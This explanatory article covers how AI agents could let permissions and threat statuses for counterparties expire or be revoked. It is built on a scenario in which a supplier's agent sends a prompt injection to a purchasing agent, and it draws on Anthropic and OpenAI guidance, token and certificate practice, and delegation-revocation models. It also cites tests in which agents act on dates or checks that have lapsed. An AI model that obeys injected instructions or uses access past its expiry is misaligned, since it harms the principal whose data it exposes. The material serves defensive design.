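# Time-limited and revocable changes in how AI agents treat the parties they deal with

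## Counterparties, changes of status and the default

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for someone. It reads messages, calls other software, places orders and makes payments. Much of this work brings it into contact with parties it does not work for, such as shops, public offices, customers and other companies' agents. Its treatment of them changes over time. An agent may open a company's accounts to an outside auditor for a month, or stop opening attachments from an address that once sent it malware. People mostly intend such changes to be temporary, but it is hard to decide when the auditor's access should end or how long the address should stay under suspicion. Security engineers face the same problem with passwords and access rights, lawyers with time limits on sanctions, and game theorists when they study how long to punish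 a broken agreement.

Suppose a company buys machine parts through a purchasing agent, and one of its suppliers also uses an agent. The purchasing agent lets the supplier's agent read the company's stock forecasts until 30 June so that the supplier can plan production. On 10 May the supplier's agent sends a message containing a prompt injection, hidden instructions that a person skimming the message would miss and that could make the purchasing agent do something the company never asked for.

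The buyer is the purchasing agent's principal, meaning a party whose instructions an agent follows and on whose behalf it acts. The supplier's agent is a counterparty, meaning a person, organisation or AI agent that an agent deals with but does not act for. These roles are relative to each agent. The supplier's agent has its own principal, and the purchasing agent is its counterparty.

Default treatment is how the agent treats a counterparty it knows nothing special about. Here that might mean answering requests for quotations and accepting invoices while keeping the forecasts closed. The default can differ between kinds of party. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, suggests that Claude can trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical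 of unreliable websites from the start.

A permission is something a counterparty may do or see beyond the default, such as reading the forecasts. A threat status is a record that a counterparty is suspected or known to be hostile. It leads to a restriction, which is treatment worse than the default in the form of refusal, limits or extra checks. After 10 May, for example, the purchasing agent might send every message from the supplier's agent to a human for inspection. The record and the restriction can last for different lengths of time, since the buyer could keep a note of the incident for years and apply the extra checks for a month.

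On 11 May the supplier's agent can hold both a permission and a threat status, and either can end without the other. If the buyer lifts the restriction in July, the supplier's agent returns to the default but does not regain its permission to read the forecasts, which ran out on 30 June. It is also unclear whom the threat status should name. The supplier may have planted the hidden text, an intruder may have taken over its agent, or the agent may have copied the text from somewhere without anyone at the supplier noticing.

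### Two directions away from the default

A permission allows a counterparty more than the default does, and a restriction allows it less. When either lapses, the counterparty returns to the default, so a supplier's agent loses access when a permission ends and regains it when a restriction ends.

Mistakes about when a change ends therefore harm different parties. If the permission runs past 30 June through an oversight, the buyer is harmed because an outside company keeps reading its forecasts. If it ends early, the supplier has to plan production without those forecasts, and the buyer may get its parts late. By contrast, a restriction that lasts too long hurts a supplier that may have repaired its agent within days, while one that ends too soon exposes the buyer to a second attack.

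So no single rule of caution covers both permissions and restrictions. Letting a status lapse whenever it is in doubt protects the buyer if the status is a permission, but exposes the buyer to risk if it is a restriction. Engineers have good reasons for making permissions short-lived, but those reasons do not automatically apply to threat statuses.

People are also more likely to notice a permission left open by mistake than a restriction left in place by mistake. The open permission may lead to a leak, which sets off an investigation. The restriction leaves very little to investigate, because it only delays some messages and sends some orders to another company. The supplier has the most reason to complain, but the purchasing agent acts for the buyer and no longer trusts the supplier's messages.

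Anthropic's rules on instructions lean towards caution in a similar way. Askell and colleagues want Claude to be warier of instructions that would unlock unusual behaviour than of instructions to behave more conservatively. If a message of doubtful origin asks Claude to stop swearing, Claude can comply, since it would do so for any user. The reasoning is sound where extra caution does almost no harm, but between companies it can do a good deal of harm. If the purchasing agent demanded proof for every permission and none for a restriction, a competitor could shut the supplier out with one forged complaint.

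### Four ways a status can end

| How the status ends | What has to happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nothing more; the date was part of the original decision | Access to the forecasts stops at the end of 30 June |
| An act of withdrawal | Someone with authority cancels the status | The buyer drops the supplier on 1 June and closes the forecasts that day |
| Fading evidence | Time passes and nothing new comes in | After two quiet years, the message of 10 May says little about how the supplier's agent behaves now |
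| A review | Someone looks at the case and decides | A security officer reads the supplier's account of the incident and removes the extra checks |

An ending at a date fixed in advance is an expiry. The deliberate withdrawal of a permission before that date is a revocation.

The four differ most when everybody forgets about the status. A status with a fixed date ends anyway. One that depends on withdrawal or review continues until somebody remembers it, which for a restriction may be never. Fading evidence falls in between, because nobody has to decide on the day, but somebody must have decided earlier how fast old evidence loses weight and how little of it is too little to act on. A buyer can combine them, for instance by setting a date for a review, but it must still choose what happens if the date passes without one, and the choice that is safe for the buyer will often be unfair to the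 supplier.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

The constitution Anthropic uses in training Claude includes an example close to the purchasing case, in which an AI agent negotiates for one person while Claude negotiates for another. The constitution classes the other AI as a "non-principal agent". Claude should be courteous to such an agent as long as it maintains basic courtesy too. Claude need not follow the agent's instructions, and may treat it with suspicion once it is clearly adversarial or acting with ill intent. Claude should treat instructions inside an email or a document as information, taking their presence into account without obeying them. On that reading, the hidden text of 10 May has no force as a command but is still evidence about whoever sent it.

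The passage on suspicion sets no end point. Two other rules in the constitution do have limits, one of time and one of subject. Claude may stay more wary for the rest of the interaction after a user states a harmful aim, and it may be more cautious with related tasks if an operator (a business that builds a product on Claude) clearly has malicious intentions. But those rules cover users and operators, who are principals. The supplier's agent is not a principal, so the passage on suspicion applies to it instead.

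Applying the time limit used for users to counterparties would not help much. A chat with a user has a fairly obvious end, but a purchasing agent may exchange messages with the same supplier every working day for years. "The interaction" could then mean a single message thread, the order it concerned, or the whole business relationship.

Claude owes courtesy to agents that are courteous now, so suspicion might likewise depend on present conduct and end when the hostility ends. But a competent attacker would then send a few friendly messages to restore trust. Anthropic says that it generally prefers good judgment to strict rules, and it could defend the open-ended wording on that ground. Yet it also lists conditions that favour firm rules, and one of them seems to apply to suspicion of a hostile agent: "the absence of firm commitments would create exploitable incentives for manipulation".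 Anthropic expects to write more detailed guidance for settings in which several AI systems work together, and a rule on ending suspicion would fit there.

OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, gives text from tools, files and quotations no authority by default (OpenAI, 2025, version of 27 October). A model should therefore read any instructions in that text as information, much as Claude should. When considering a tool call, the model should also judge how trustworthy the tool and any counterparty are. If it judges afresh at each call, no status carries over, so none has to expire. But an agent that worked this way would deal with the supplier's agent on 11 May without considering anything from the day before. An agent with a memory would take the earlier message into account, and would then have to decide how much an old message should count.

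The 2025 text is much more definite about the agent's own authority. A model working on a long task needs an agreed "scope of autonomy" that sets what it may do, what it may spend and what data it may use. Every scope must include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the model stops until someone confirms a new scope. OpenAI added its principles for agents in September 2025 in connection with the release of ChatGPT Agent, according to its *Model Release Notes*. If a user reveals an illicit purpose, the model should refuse even information that it would have given in another context, and OpenAI sets no time limit on the refusal.

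In one of the Spec's worked examples in 2025, a user tells the model to follow the security instructions on the company's internal wiki, but an attacker has altered the page to include directions to disable two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrative access. The model should stop, describe what looks wrong and ask the user to confirm before it changes anything. The user's permission was genuine when given, but the later change to the page suspends it. The user, as principal, decides whether it resumes.

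OpenAI has since replaced that version. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) introduced a text organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new wording and found the order of authority among instructions essentially unchanged. The new text lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk; the 2025 text mentioned it as one cause of misaligned goals. OpenAI also moved the section on side effects, which in 2025 held the sentence about counterparties, from root level to user level. A user can therefore explicitly set that section aside, which nobody can do with a root rule. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he also reports an AI model's opinion that it changes little in practice.

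A new section on context, meaning what a model knows from earlier conversations, stored memories, files and tools, is more useful for the question of how changes in treatment end. As Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, a model should weigh the benefit of using such material against risks that include its being out of date. It should not turn a request made in one situation into a lasting preference unless the user says so. In one example, an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the payee's bank details have changed. The standing permission stays in place, but the new details interrupt it until a person has checked them. OpenAI wrote the section mainly with users' own information in mind, so applying it to a memory of a supplier's misconduct extends it. The extension seems natural, since a two-year-old note about a hostile message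 can also be out of date.

The constitution appears to have changed less. At the end of November 2026 the web page for Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* still carried almost the same preface as the January document, including a warning that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution's ideals. OpenAI similarly admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). A buyer that needs a restriction to end on a certain day would be unwise to rely on the model's training to end it.

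### What a rule has to settle

The buyer therefore needs its own rule, which must first define what triggers a threat status. One hidden instruction might be enough, or the buyer might wait until someone confirms that it was an attack. A warning from another company is weaker evidence than either, and may justify a lighter restriction or none.

The buyer also has to choose the date from which the restriction is counted. A ninety-day restriction counted from the message of 10 May ends on 8 August. If the buyer's staff discover the hidden text only on 1 June and count from then, it ends on 30 August, and the supplier is restricted for 22 more days because the buyer was slow. The length also needs a reason, such as the time a repair takes, the rate at which evidence goes stale or the wish to deter a repeat.

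The rule must also cover renewal. A second hostile message presumably restarts the time limit, but it is less clear what effect a clumsy, harmless error should have, or a long silence in which the supplier's agent had no chance to behave well or badly. The rule must also specify who may lift the status early. The supplier's agent cannot lift it on its own word. Whether the purchasing agent may lift it, or only a person at the buyer, depends on how easily someone could persuade the agent to do so.

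Finally, a record may remain after the restriction ends. The buyer may want to keep the entry for 10 May so that it can recognise a pattern later. But if the purchasing agent still reads that entry and gives the supplier worse terms because of it, the restriction has in effect continued. The supplier may also ask whether the entry is gone. According to Cornelißen, the new Model Spec prohibits a model from claiming that something has been deleted or forgotten when it does not know that to be true.

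## Ending a single permission by expiry or revocation

The supplier's permission to read the forecasts ends on 30 June only if some software refuses the supplier's agent on 1 July. The buyer may also want to end it sooner, for instance after the message of 10 May. Expiry and early revocation both depend on a credential, the data that the supplier's agent presents to show what it may do. Agents mostly present tokens, short records that an issuer has usually signed. Websites present certificates, which tie a web address to a cryptographic key.

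### Checking a credential

Suppose the supplier's agent asks for the latest forecast on 20 June and attaches a token. A small program, the gate, controls access to the buyer's forecasts. It first checks who issued the token. The buyer's token server signed the token with a private key, and the gate tests the signature with the matching public key. Anyone can sign a token, so the gate also needs a list of issuers whose signatures it accepts. It then checks what the token covers, which might be only reading the forecasts for machine parts. The token should also name the forecast service as its destination, so that a token for submitting invoices cannot open the forecasts. The gate then compares the token's end time with its own clock.

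The gate can do all of this without contacting anyone, because the token contains everything it needs. But the token does not change after the issuer signs it, so the gate needs outside information to determine whether the buyer has since withdrawn the permission.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific action. It recommends that software decide whether to allow each use of a tool, instead of trusting the agent once at the start. Many tokens also work for whoever holds them. Tying a token to a secret key that only the supplier's agent has makes a stolen copy useless, but it does not stop an intruder who has taken over the agent itself.

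### Leases and clocks

An end date is most useful when the parties cannot reach each other. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes such a case in networks where workstations keep local copies of files from a central server. A lease is a permission that lasts for a short fixed term unless the holder renews it. The server might let a workstation rely on its copy of a program for ten seconds and agree not to change the program in that time without the workstation's approval. When someone installs a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If a workstation has crashed and cannot reply, the server only has to wait until that lease runs out. Both machines have the end time from the start, so the lease can end without any message between them.

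The Andrew file system, which Gray and Cheriton discuss for comparison, instead notified workstations of changes and set no time limit on their copies. If a notice could not get through, the server changed the file anyway, and the workstation might keep using its old copy. Workstations checked in with the server every ten minutes to limit how long this could last.

Leases also help when the issuer fails. A server that loses its list of leaseholders in a crash needs to have stored only the longest term it ever granted, and can wait that long after restarting. If the buyer lost its record of tokens but knew that none lasted more than five minutes, it could stop issuing them, wait five minutes and be sure that all had ended.

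The holder has to stop a little before the issuer does. Part of the term has gone by the time the lease arrives, and the two clocks may disagree. Gray and Cheriton therefore give the holder a shorter term:

t_c = max(0, t_s − d − ε)

Here t_c is the holder's term, t_s is the term at the server, d is the time the grant takes to arrive and ε is the allowance for clock error. If a five-minute token takes 3 seconds to arrive and the clocks may differ by up to 20 seconds, the supplier's agent should treat the token as lasting 277 seconds. A 20-second token would be unusable under those conditions.

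With shared files, a server clock that runs fast or a workstation clock that runs slow is dangerous, because either can let the server change a file while the workstation still relies on the old copy. The opposite errors only cause unnecessary requests. With the forecasts, the supplier's agent must present its token at every read and the gate checks expiry against its own clock alone, so the dangerous error is a gate clock that runs slow. Designers also sometimes allow extra time on purpose. The standard for JSON Web Tokens, a common format, permits a leeway for clock differences of "usually no more than a few minutes", which could nearly double the life of a five-minute token.

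Gray and Cheriton assume that machines may crash or lose messages but do not cheat. A hostile agent would ignore its own deadline, so the gate has to enforce it. Expiry also does not recover forecasts that the supplier's agent copied while its token was valid.

Short terms require extra requests, though fewer than one might expect. If a holder makes R reads per second, one request for a lease of t_c seconds covers about 1 + R·t_c reads. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads per second on their system, so a ten-second lease covered roughly 9.6 reads and cut checking traffic to about a tenth of what it would be with a check at every read. But a supplier's agent that looks at the forecasts once an hour gains almost nothing from a five-minute lease, so the buyer might as well decide afresh each time.

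### How news of a revocation travels

To end a permission early, the buyer has to notify every gate that would accept the token, including those at any companies the supplier's agent has passed it to. One method is for the issuer to publish a revocation list, which contains the serial numbers of withdrawn credentials and which each gate downloads periodically. A gate that downloads the list once a day can keep accepting a withdrawn token for almost 24 hours.

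A gate can instead check a credential with its issuer each time the credential is used. Browsers did this for website certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) gives privacy as the main reason, because each query revealed to the issuer which website a visitor at a given internet address was opening. The service was also expensive to run, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Let's Encrypt now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Privacy is less of a concern for a buyer that issues its own tokens, because the queries stay inside the company. If an outside identity provider issues them, that provider learns each time the supplier's agent reads the forecasts.

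Online checks also need a rule for when the status server does not answer. Browsers have generally let the connection go ahead, since otherwise a fault at one issuer would block every site that uses it. But an attacker who can tamper with the network can also block the query, so this rule gives the least protection during an attack. The buyer can be stricter with its forecasts, because a wrong refusal might delay the supplier's planning by only an hour.

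The issuer can also announce a cancellation without waiting for a query. OAuth is a widely used standard for giving one program limited access to another, and a 2013 extension lets a program ask the issuer to cancel a token. However, a gate that checks only signatures and end times will keep accepting the token until it expires. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, finalised in 2025, addresses this by letting a sender deliver signed notices of security events to a receiver over a stream they have set up. A companion standard, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile, defines some of those notices, such as those for a revoked session or a changed credential. If the buyer's security team cancels the supplier's session at 14:00, the gate can receive a notice and refuse the next request seconds later.

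Here too, a receiver that gets no messages can't tell whether nothing has happened or the connection has broken. The framework lets the receiver request a test message, and a short token lifetime limits the harm if it doesn't request one.

### How long a stolen token stays useful

Let R be the time left on a token when a thief copies it. Let D be the time until someone notices, P the time the news takes to reach the gates, and C the time for which a gate may go on using an older answer that it has stored. The thief can then misuse the token for at most

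exposure = min(R, D + P + C)

Suppose 1,000 counterparties hold tokens from the buyer, and a thief copies one just after the buyer issues it.

| | 24-hour token | 5-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals a day for 1,000 counterparties | 1,000 | 288,000 |
| Misuse if the buyer notices after three days | 24 hours | 5 minutes |
| Misuse if the buyer notices after two hours and the news takes ten minutes to take effect | 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
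| Misuse if the buyer notices after one minute and a pushed signal takes ten seconds | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |

When detection is slow, expiry provides most of the protection. Fast revocation helps only buyers that also notice thefts quickly, and few can count on doing so.

The 288,000 daily renewals come to little more than three a second, far fewer than the 140,000-plus queries a second that Let's Encrypt's status service handled. The bigger problem with short tokens is that everyone depends on the token server. If each agent renews after two-thirds of the term, a 24-hour token leaves eight hours to repair a broken server, while a five-minute token leaves 100 seconds before the first suppliers lose access through no fault of their own.

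The formula also holds only if the thief cannot renew the token. An intruder who controls the supplier's agent can get a new token every five minutes until somebody notices. The exposure then lasts for D plus the time left on the last token, or D + P + C if the revocation takes effect sooner. If detection takes three days, the intruder has at least three days of access with either kind of token. Short tokens therefore protect well against stolen copies but poorly against a compromised agent, which may be what the buyer faced on 10 May.

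### The web's move to shorter certificates

The web has tried both expiry and revocation at a very large scale and now relies more on expiry. The first rules set by the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate issuers and browser makers, allowed certificates to last up to 60 months. By 2025 the maximum was 398 days. According to Feisty Duck's *The Slow Death of OCSP*, in August 2023 the forum made online status checks optional and revocation lists compulsory, and opened the way for very short-lived certificates.

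The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) set a timetable for cutting the maximum validity period of certificates to 47 days. Twenty-five issuers voted for it and five abstained, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla also voted for it. Supporters argued that a certificate records facts as they stood on the day of issue, and that those facts become less reliable as domains and keys change hands. Revocation needs several parties to act, and often one of them does not. Issuers must revoke certain faulty certificates within 24 hours, but according to the ballot text, "revocation does not consistently occur as expected", whereas validity periods and their enforcement are "incredibly reliable".

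In a statement reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*, TWCA, a Taiwanese issuer that abstained, agreed that shorter certificates reduce risk but called the last cut, from 100 days to 47, too drastic. TWCA saw no way to show users how much danger remained at 100 days, and feared that sites unable to automate renewal might give up encrypted connections. The exposure formula partly supports TWCA. The last cut makes no difference if the owner discovers a theft within a week and browsers act on the revocation. It helps when nobody notices a theft for months or when browsers miss a revocation, but the supporters gave no estimate of how common those cases are.

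The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* limit certificates issued since 15 March 2026 to 200 days. The limit falls further to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 47 on 15 March 2029. Certificates issued before each date keep their original term, so a 398-day certificate issued on 14 March 2026 will work until April 2027.

Let's Encrypt is shortening its certificate lifetimes ahead of the timetable. Its *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) says the default will fall from 90 days to 64 on 10 February 2027, and to 45 in 2028. Subscribers can already choose 45-day or six-day certificates. Hoffman-Andrews (2026), in *Shorter Certificate Lifetimes and Rate Limits*, expects the number of renewals to double, because sites will renew a 45-day certificate around day 30, whereas they now renew a 90-day one around day 60. Let's Encrypt advises site owners to search their scripts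 for fixed renewal intervals such as 80 or 83 days. A script that renews every 83 days works with a 90-day certificate but would leave a site without a valid one for 19 days under the 64-day default.

Issuers must also check more often that a certificate's applicant controls the web address. They can reuse an earlier check, but the forum is cutting the maximum age of such a check from 398 days to 10, and Let's Encrypt plans to cut it to seven hours in 2028. Without this change, a former owner could keep renewing a certificate using an old check. Similarly, if the token server renews the buyer's tokens without checking whether the supplier still has a contract, the short term protects against stolen copies but does not end the permission.

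### When the task ends before the token

A time limit is a guess about how long the work will take. If the supplier finishes its production plan on 3 June, its permission to read the forecasts lasts another 27 days, even though the supplier no longer needs them.

Many companies set no expiry date at all. BlueFlag Security found that 99% of the code-repository tokens it measured had none (Pogorelec, 2026, *99% of repository access tokens never expire*). Some 84% allowed changes to the code, and 47% had gone unused for more than 90 days without anyone revoking them. Arrakis Security examined thousands of AI agents at its customers over 12 weeks and found that 19% used non-expiring keys or tokens embedded in their settings (Pogorelec, 2026, *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*). About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days.

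Both companies sell security products, and neither company's figures come from a random sample of businesses. The counts of missing expiry dates are still fairly reliable for the systems they examined, since a token either has a date or does not. The count of dormant agents is less reliable, because an agent that prepares a quarterly report will look abandoned after 60 days. It is harder to explain the 44% of agents that had not run for 180 days that way.

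The buyer can limit a permission by something other than the calendar:

| Limit | How it might apply to the forecasts | Where it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Access stops at the end of 30 June | The task finishes early, or runs late and loses access |
| Task | Access stops when the supplier's plan is final | Nobody records that the task is finished, and the supplier has little reason to |
| Number of uses | The supplier's agent may read the forecasts 20 times | Failed requests use up the count, or unused reads remain available for years |
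| Event | Access stops if the contract ends or the buyer records a threat status | The event happens but no one reports it to the gate |

Of these limits, only a time limit needs no further information, so the buyer should always include one. The permission can then end when the plan is final, after 20 reads or on 30 June, whichever comes first. The event limit needs more care. If a threat status automatically cancelled the permission, the supplier would lose seven weeks of forecasts after a false alarm on 10 May. Suspending access until someone has checked the message is less harsh and protects the buyer equally well in the meantime.

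*The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026) proposes that software decide on each action separately. An ordinary token specifies what its holder may access, but does not record how much money the agent has already spent that day. Under AADP, a gate sends the exact action and its values to a decision service before the action happens. The service checks budgets, human approvals and an emergency stop. An approval counts only if it is unexpired, unused and given for an equivalent action. If the service sets a deadline and receives no response by then, the permit becomes void and the service releases the money it had set aside.

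The protocol is one person's draft, not an adopted standard, and it works only where the gates and the decision service trust one another. The buyer could use it to govern its own purchasing agent and the gate in front of the forecasts, but not software that the supplier runs.

### Frequent renewal and tired approvers

Short limits can backfire if a person has to approve each renewal, because people who see the same question all day stop reading it. Attackers exploit this. In 2022, someone with a stolen password for a contractor's Uber account triggered repeated login requests until, according to Uber, the contractor accepted one.

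At five seconds per decision, 288,000 renewals would take 400 hours of human attention every day. To stop the interruptions, the buyer would soon install a button that approves everything or give suppliers tokens that never expire. A security measure that people find unbearable can leave them less secure than before, as in TWCA's worry about websites giving up encryption.

But renewal can be automatic. When Let's Encrypt started in 2015, it chose a 90-day certificate lifetime because that was short enough to encourage automation and long enough for people to manage by hand, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. It is now comfortable with shorter lifetimes because automatic renewal software is much more common. The buyer's token server can likewise renew a five-minute token by itself as long as the contract is in force, the plan is unfinished and no one has suspended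 the supplier. It should stop renewing it on 30 June regardless. A person at the buyer then has to decide only when granting access and if the supplier asks for more time or data.

Some requests will still need a human. Saha's protocol lets an agent read freely and take certain actions automatically if they are reversible or within a budget, but requires approval for the rest, including anything irreversible. If the buyer's rules require confirmation for most orders, the approver will be as tired as before.

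### Whether a language model can watch the clock

A gate compares two dates in ordinary code and gets the answer right every time. A purchasing agent built on a language model might instead compare the dates itself, using a note in its memory that the supplier may read the forecasts until 30 June. Recent tests suggest that the buyer should not leave the comparison to the model.

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, gave five models an old conversation about a dated event, such as a medical check-up on 6 May, and had the user return weeks later to ask how to plan the evening. The models reliably used the clock tool they were given, but many still told the user to prepare for the check-up, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that the date had passed. The error disappeared when the researchers gave the models today's date, the date of the event and a statement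 that the event was over. Models that avoided the error often assumed instead that the user had attended.

The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, and the five models did not include the leading ones from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The failure is still worrying for permissions, because an agent could look up the date on 2 July, recognise that the supplier's access had ended, and send the forecast anyway.

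Stronger models differ widely in how well they keep time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked agents to work on tasks for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in 4% and typically missed by a factor of 2.9. When asked to work 16 times as long on the same task, Fable worked only 1.9 times as long. These agents could check a clock. When they estimated how long a finished run had taken from a record without time cues, their typical error was 1.9 times as large for Fable and 2.5 times as large for Astra as it was with the cues.

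These results are only indirectly relevant to permissions, because filling an hour with work is a different skill from honouring an end date. They are more relevant to an instruction such as "use this access for an hour and then stop", which requires the model to keep track of the time. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal et al., 2026) tested something closer to this in negotiations lasting four to six minutes. Agents that saw the remaining time at every turn did better than agents that knew only the overall limit.

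A model may also have to judge whether an earlier check is still current. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng et al., 2025) varied the gap before a user's last question and examined whether agents repeated an earlier tool call. According to Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's summary of the results, agents kept failing even when the messages had timestamps. A purchasing agent that confirmed a supplier's access in the morning could easily rely on that answer all day.

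The gate should therefore make the comparison and refuse the request on 1 July, whatever the model concludes. The purchasing agent still needs the outcome to deal sensibly with the supplier. A more useful message than the date alone would state that the permission ended yesterday and that only a named manager can extend it.

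## Withdrawing a permission that has been passed along a chain

A supplier seldom makes a whole part itself, so the buyer may let it share the forecasts with other companies. Suppose the buyer (A) gives the supplier's agent (B) and a freight company's agent (C) access to the forecasts and allows both to pass it on. Both give access to a foundry (D), which casts the metal and ships it through the freight company. The foundry then gives access to its metal dealer (E).

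| Grant | Date |
|---|---|
| A → B | 1 March |
| A → C | 2 March |
| B → D | 10 March |
| D → E | 20 March |
| C → D | 1 April |

A delegation chain is a series of grants in which each holder passes some of its permission to the next. Two chains run from the buyer to the dealer, one through the supplier and one through the freight company.

On 11 May, after the hidden instructions arrive, the buyer withdraws its grant to the supplier (B). B has no other source of access and should lose it. The foundry (D) still has a grant from the freight company (C), which has permission directly from the buyer. D therefore has independent support, meaning a chain back to the owner that avoids the withdrawn grant, so D and E should keep access. If the buyer also withdraws C's grant, no chain remains, and D and E should normally lose access.

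Software can revoke too much or too little. If it deletes everything below B, it cuts off a foundry that did nothing wrong and had valid permission from someone else. If it spares every party that still holds some grant, outsiders may keep reading the forecasts after the buyer has withdrawn all the permissions they relied on.

### System R and the order of grants

Database designers worked on this problem in the 1970s. System R, an IBM database, let anyone who created a table give other users the right to read or change it, and to pass that right on. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) defined revocation so that the result must be the same as if the revoked grant had never occurred. In effect, the system replays the list of grants without the revoked one and drops any that would have failed.

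The rule has to handle loops. Suppose the foundry had also given access back to the supplier on 15 March. After the buyer withdraws both of its grants, the supplier and the foundry still hold grants from each other, so each appears to have a source, although neither has a link to the buyer. System R therefore put a time on every grant and let a grant stand only if the grantor had an earlier one that was still valid. The supplier made its grant to the foundry on 10 March, before it received the foundry's grant on 15 March, so the later grant cannot support the earlier one. Both are revoked.

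Because System R compares the times of grants, it would also cut off the metal dealer if the buyer withdrew only B's grant. The foundry would keep its access through C, but that access dates from 1 April. The foundry gave the dealer access on 20 March, when its only source was the supplier, B, so without B it had nothing to pass on. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) works through a graph with the same order of grants and the same outcome. Cutting off the dealer does little for the buyer's security, because the foundry can immediately give the dealer access again.

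The foundry could have repeated its grant to the dealer on 5 April, once it had C's support, but in System R this would not have helped. The system kept only the earlier of two identical grants, because keeping only the later one could have undone onward grants that the dealer had made in between. In 1978 Ronald Fagin showed that the mechanism could forbid actions that should have been allowed. His correction was to keep every repeated grant, so that the grant of 5 April survives the withdrawal of B and the dealer keeps its access.

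Griffiths and Wade also considered the opposite complaint from an owner. The buyer may have given B access for one project and expect everyone on that project to lose access when B does, but it cannot predict whether they will because it cannot see their other grants. System R's designers proposed optional labels for this. If the companies pass the buyer's label down the chain through B, withdrawing the labelled grant also ends the dealer's labelled access, even though the foundry can still read the forecasts through C.

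### Three choices in every withdrawal

Recursive revocation, as in System R, can remove too much access. Bertino and colleagues give the example of an employee who changes jobs. Revoking the employee's old permissions would also delete the access the employee had properly given to coworkers, and disable programs that relied on it. The researchers proposed a second kind of revocation that leaves those grants in place.

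In 2001 Åsa Hagström and colleagues sorted such variants by three yes-or-no choices, which give eight schemes. Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues (2014), in *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP*, restate them as step-by-step rules. Under these rules, a permission depends only on whether a chain to the owner exists, so the dealer is not disadvantaged by the dates of the grants.

Propagation is the choice of whether a withdrawal should affect parties further down the chain. In a local withdrawal, the system deletes A → B and B → D, then issues a new grant A → D so that only B loses anything. In a global withdrawal, it issues no replacement. The foundry keeps its access either way on 11 May, because it still has C's grant. If the buyer later withdraws C's grant too, the foundry and the dealer keep their access only if B's withdrawal was local, because the new grant still covers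 them. Local withdrawal suits cases where a supplier has merely handed the work to someone else. It also makes the buyer the direct grantor to a foundry it may never have dealt with, so Bertino and colleagues suggest telling the revoker about such grants or logging who first made them.

Dominance concerns other people's grants to the same party. Suppose the freight company had also given the supplier's agent access to the forecasts. A weak withdrawal removes only the buyer's own grant, so the supplier's agent can still read the forecasts through the freight company's grant. If the buyer withdraws permission after a hostile message, a weak withdrawal therefore might not cut off the agent's access. A strong withdrawal also removes the freight company's grant, because the company's power to make it came from the buyer.

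Resilience is whether a revocation holds against later grants. If the system deletes B's grant, the freight company can give B access on 12 May. The buyer can instead record a standing denial, which leaves the old grants on file but inactive. Cramer and Casini's *Postulates for Revocation Schemes* describes a version in which the denial also overrules later grants to B until someone removes it. If the message of 10 May turns out to be a false alarm, the buyer can restore the old arrangement by removing the denial, whereas after a deletion it would have to rebuild the chain.

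A standing denial therefore treats the supplier worse than the default, since the supplier could not receive the forecasts from C but a company that the buyer had never heard of could. This makes the denial a restriction, so it needs an end date or a review, which a plain deletion does not.

| Why the buyer withdraws B's grant | Suitable choice | Effect on the others |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier has passed the work to another firm | Local, weak, deletion | D and E keep access, and A becomes a direct grantor to D |
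| The supplier's agent sent a suspicious message that nobody has yet investigated | Global, strong, standing denial with a review date | D and E should keep access through C, and the buyer can restore B's chain |
| The supplier planted the message | Global, strong, standing denial with a longer term | Anyone relying only on B loses access |

Published definitions of the same scheme can give different results for D, the foundry. Under the 2014 rules, a strong global deletion of B's grant doesn't affect the foundry, which never loses its right because it also has a grant from C, the freight company. *Dynamics in Delegation and Revocation Schemes*, by Aucher, Barker and colleagues, follows Hagström's account more closely. Under its conditions, a strong global deletion also applies to everyone below B, and other grants to those parties survive only if the grantor's authority is independent of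 the revoker. The freight company got its authority from the buyer, so its grant to the foundry is deleted, and the dealer loses access too.

Cramer and Casini object that this makes the outcome depend on an accident of timing. If the supplier gives the freight company access just before the buyer's strong global deletion, the freight company counts as a party below the supplier and loses even the permission it received directly from the buyer. If the supplier tries a moment later, the freight company is unaffected. A hostile supplier that expected to be cut off could use this to make the freight company lose its permission too. The buyer would do better with a rule that protects any party with a chain of permissions that doesn't pass through the supplier.

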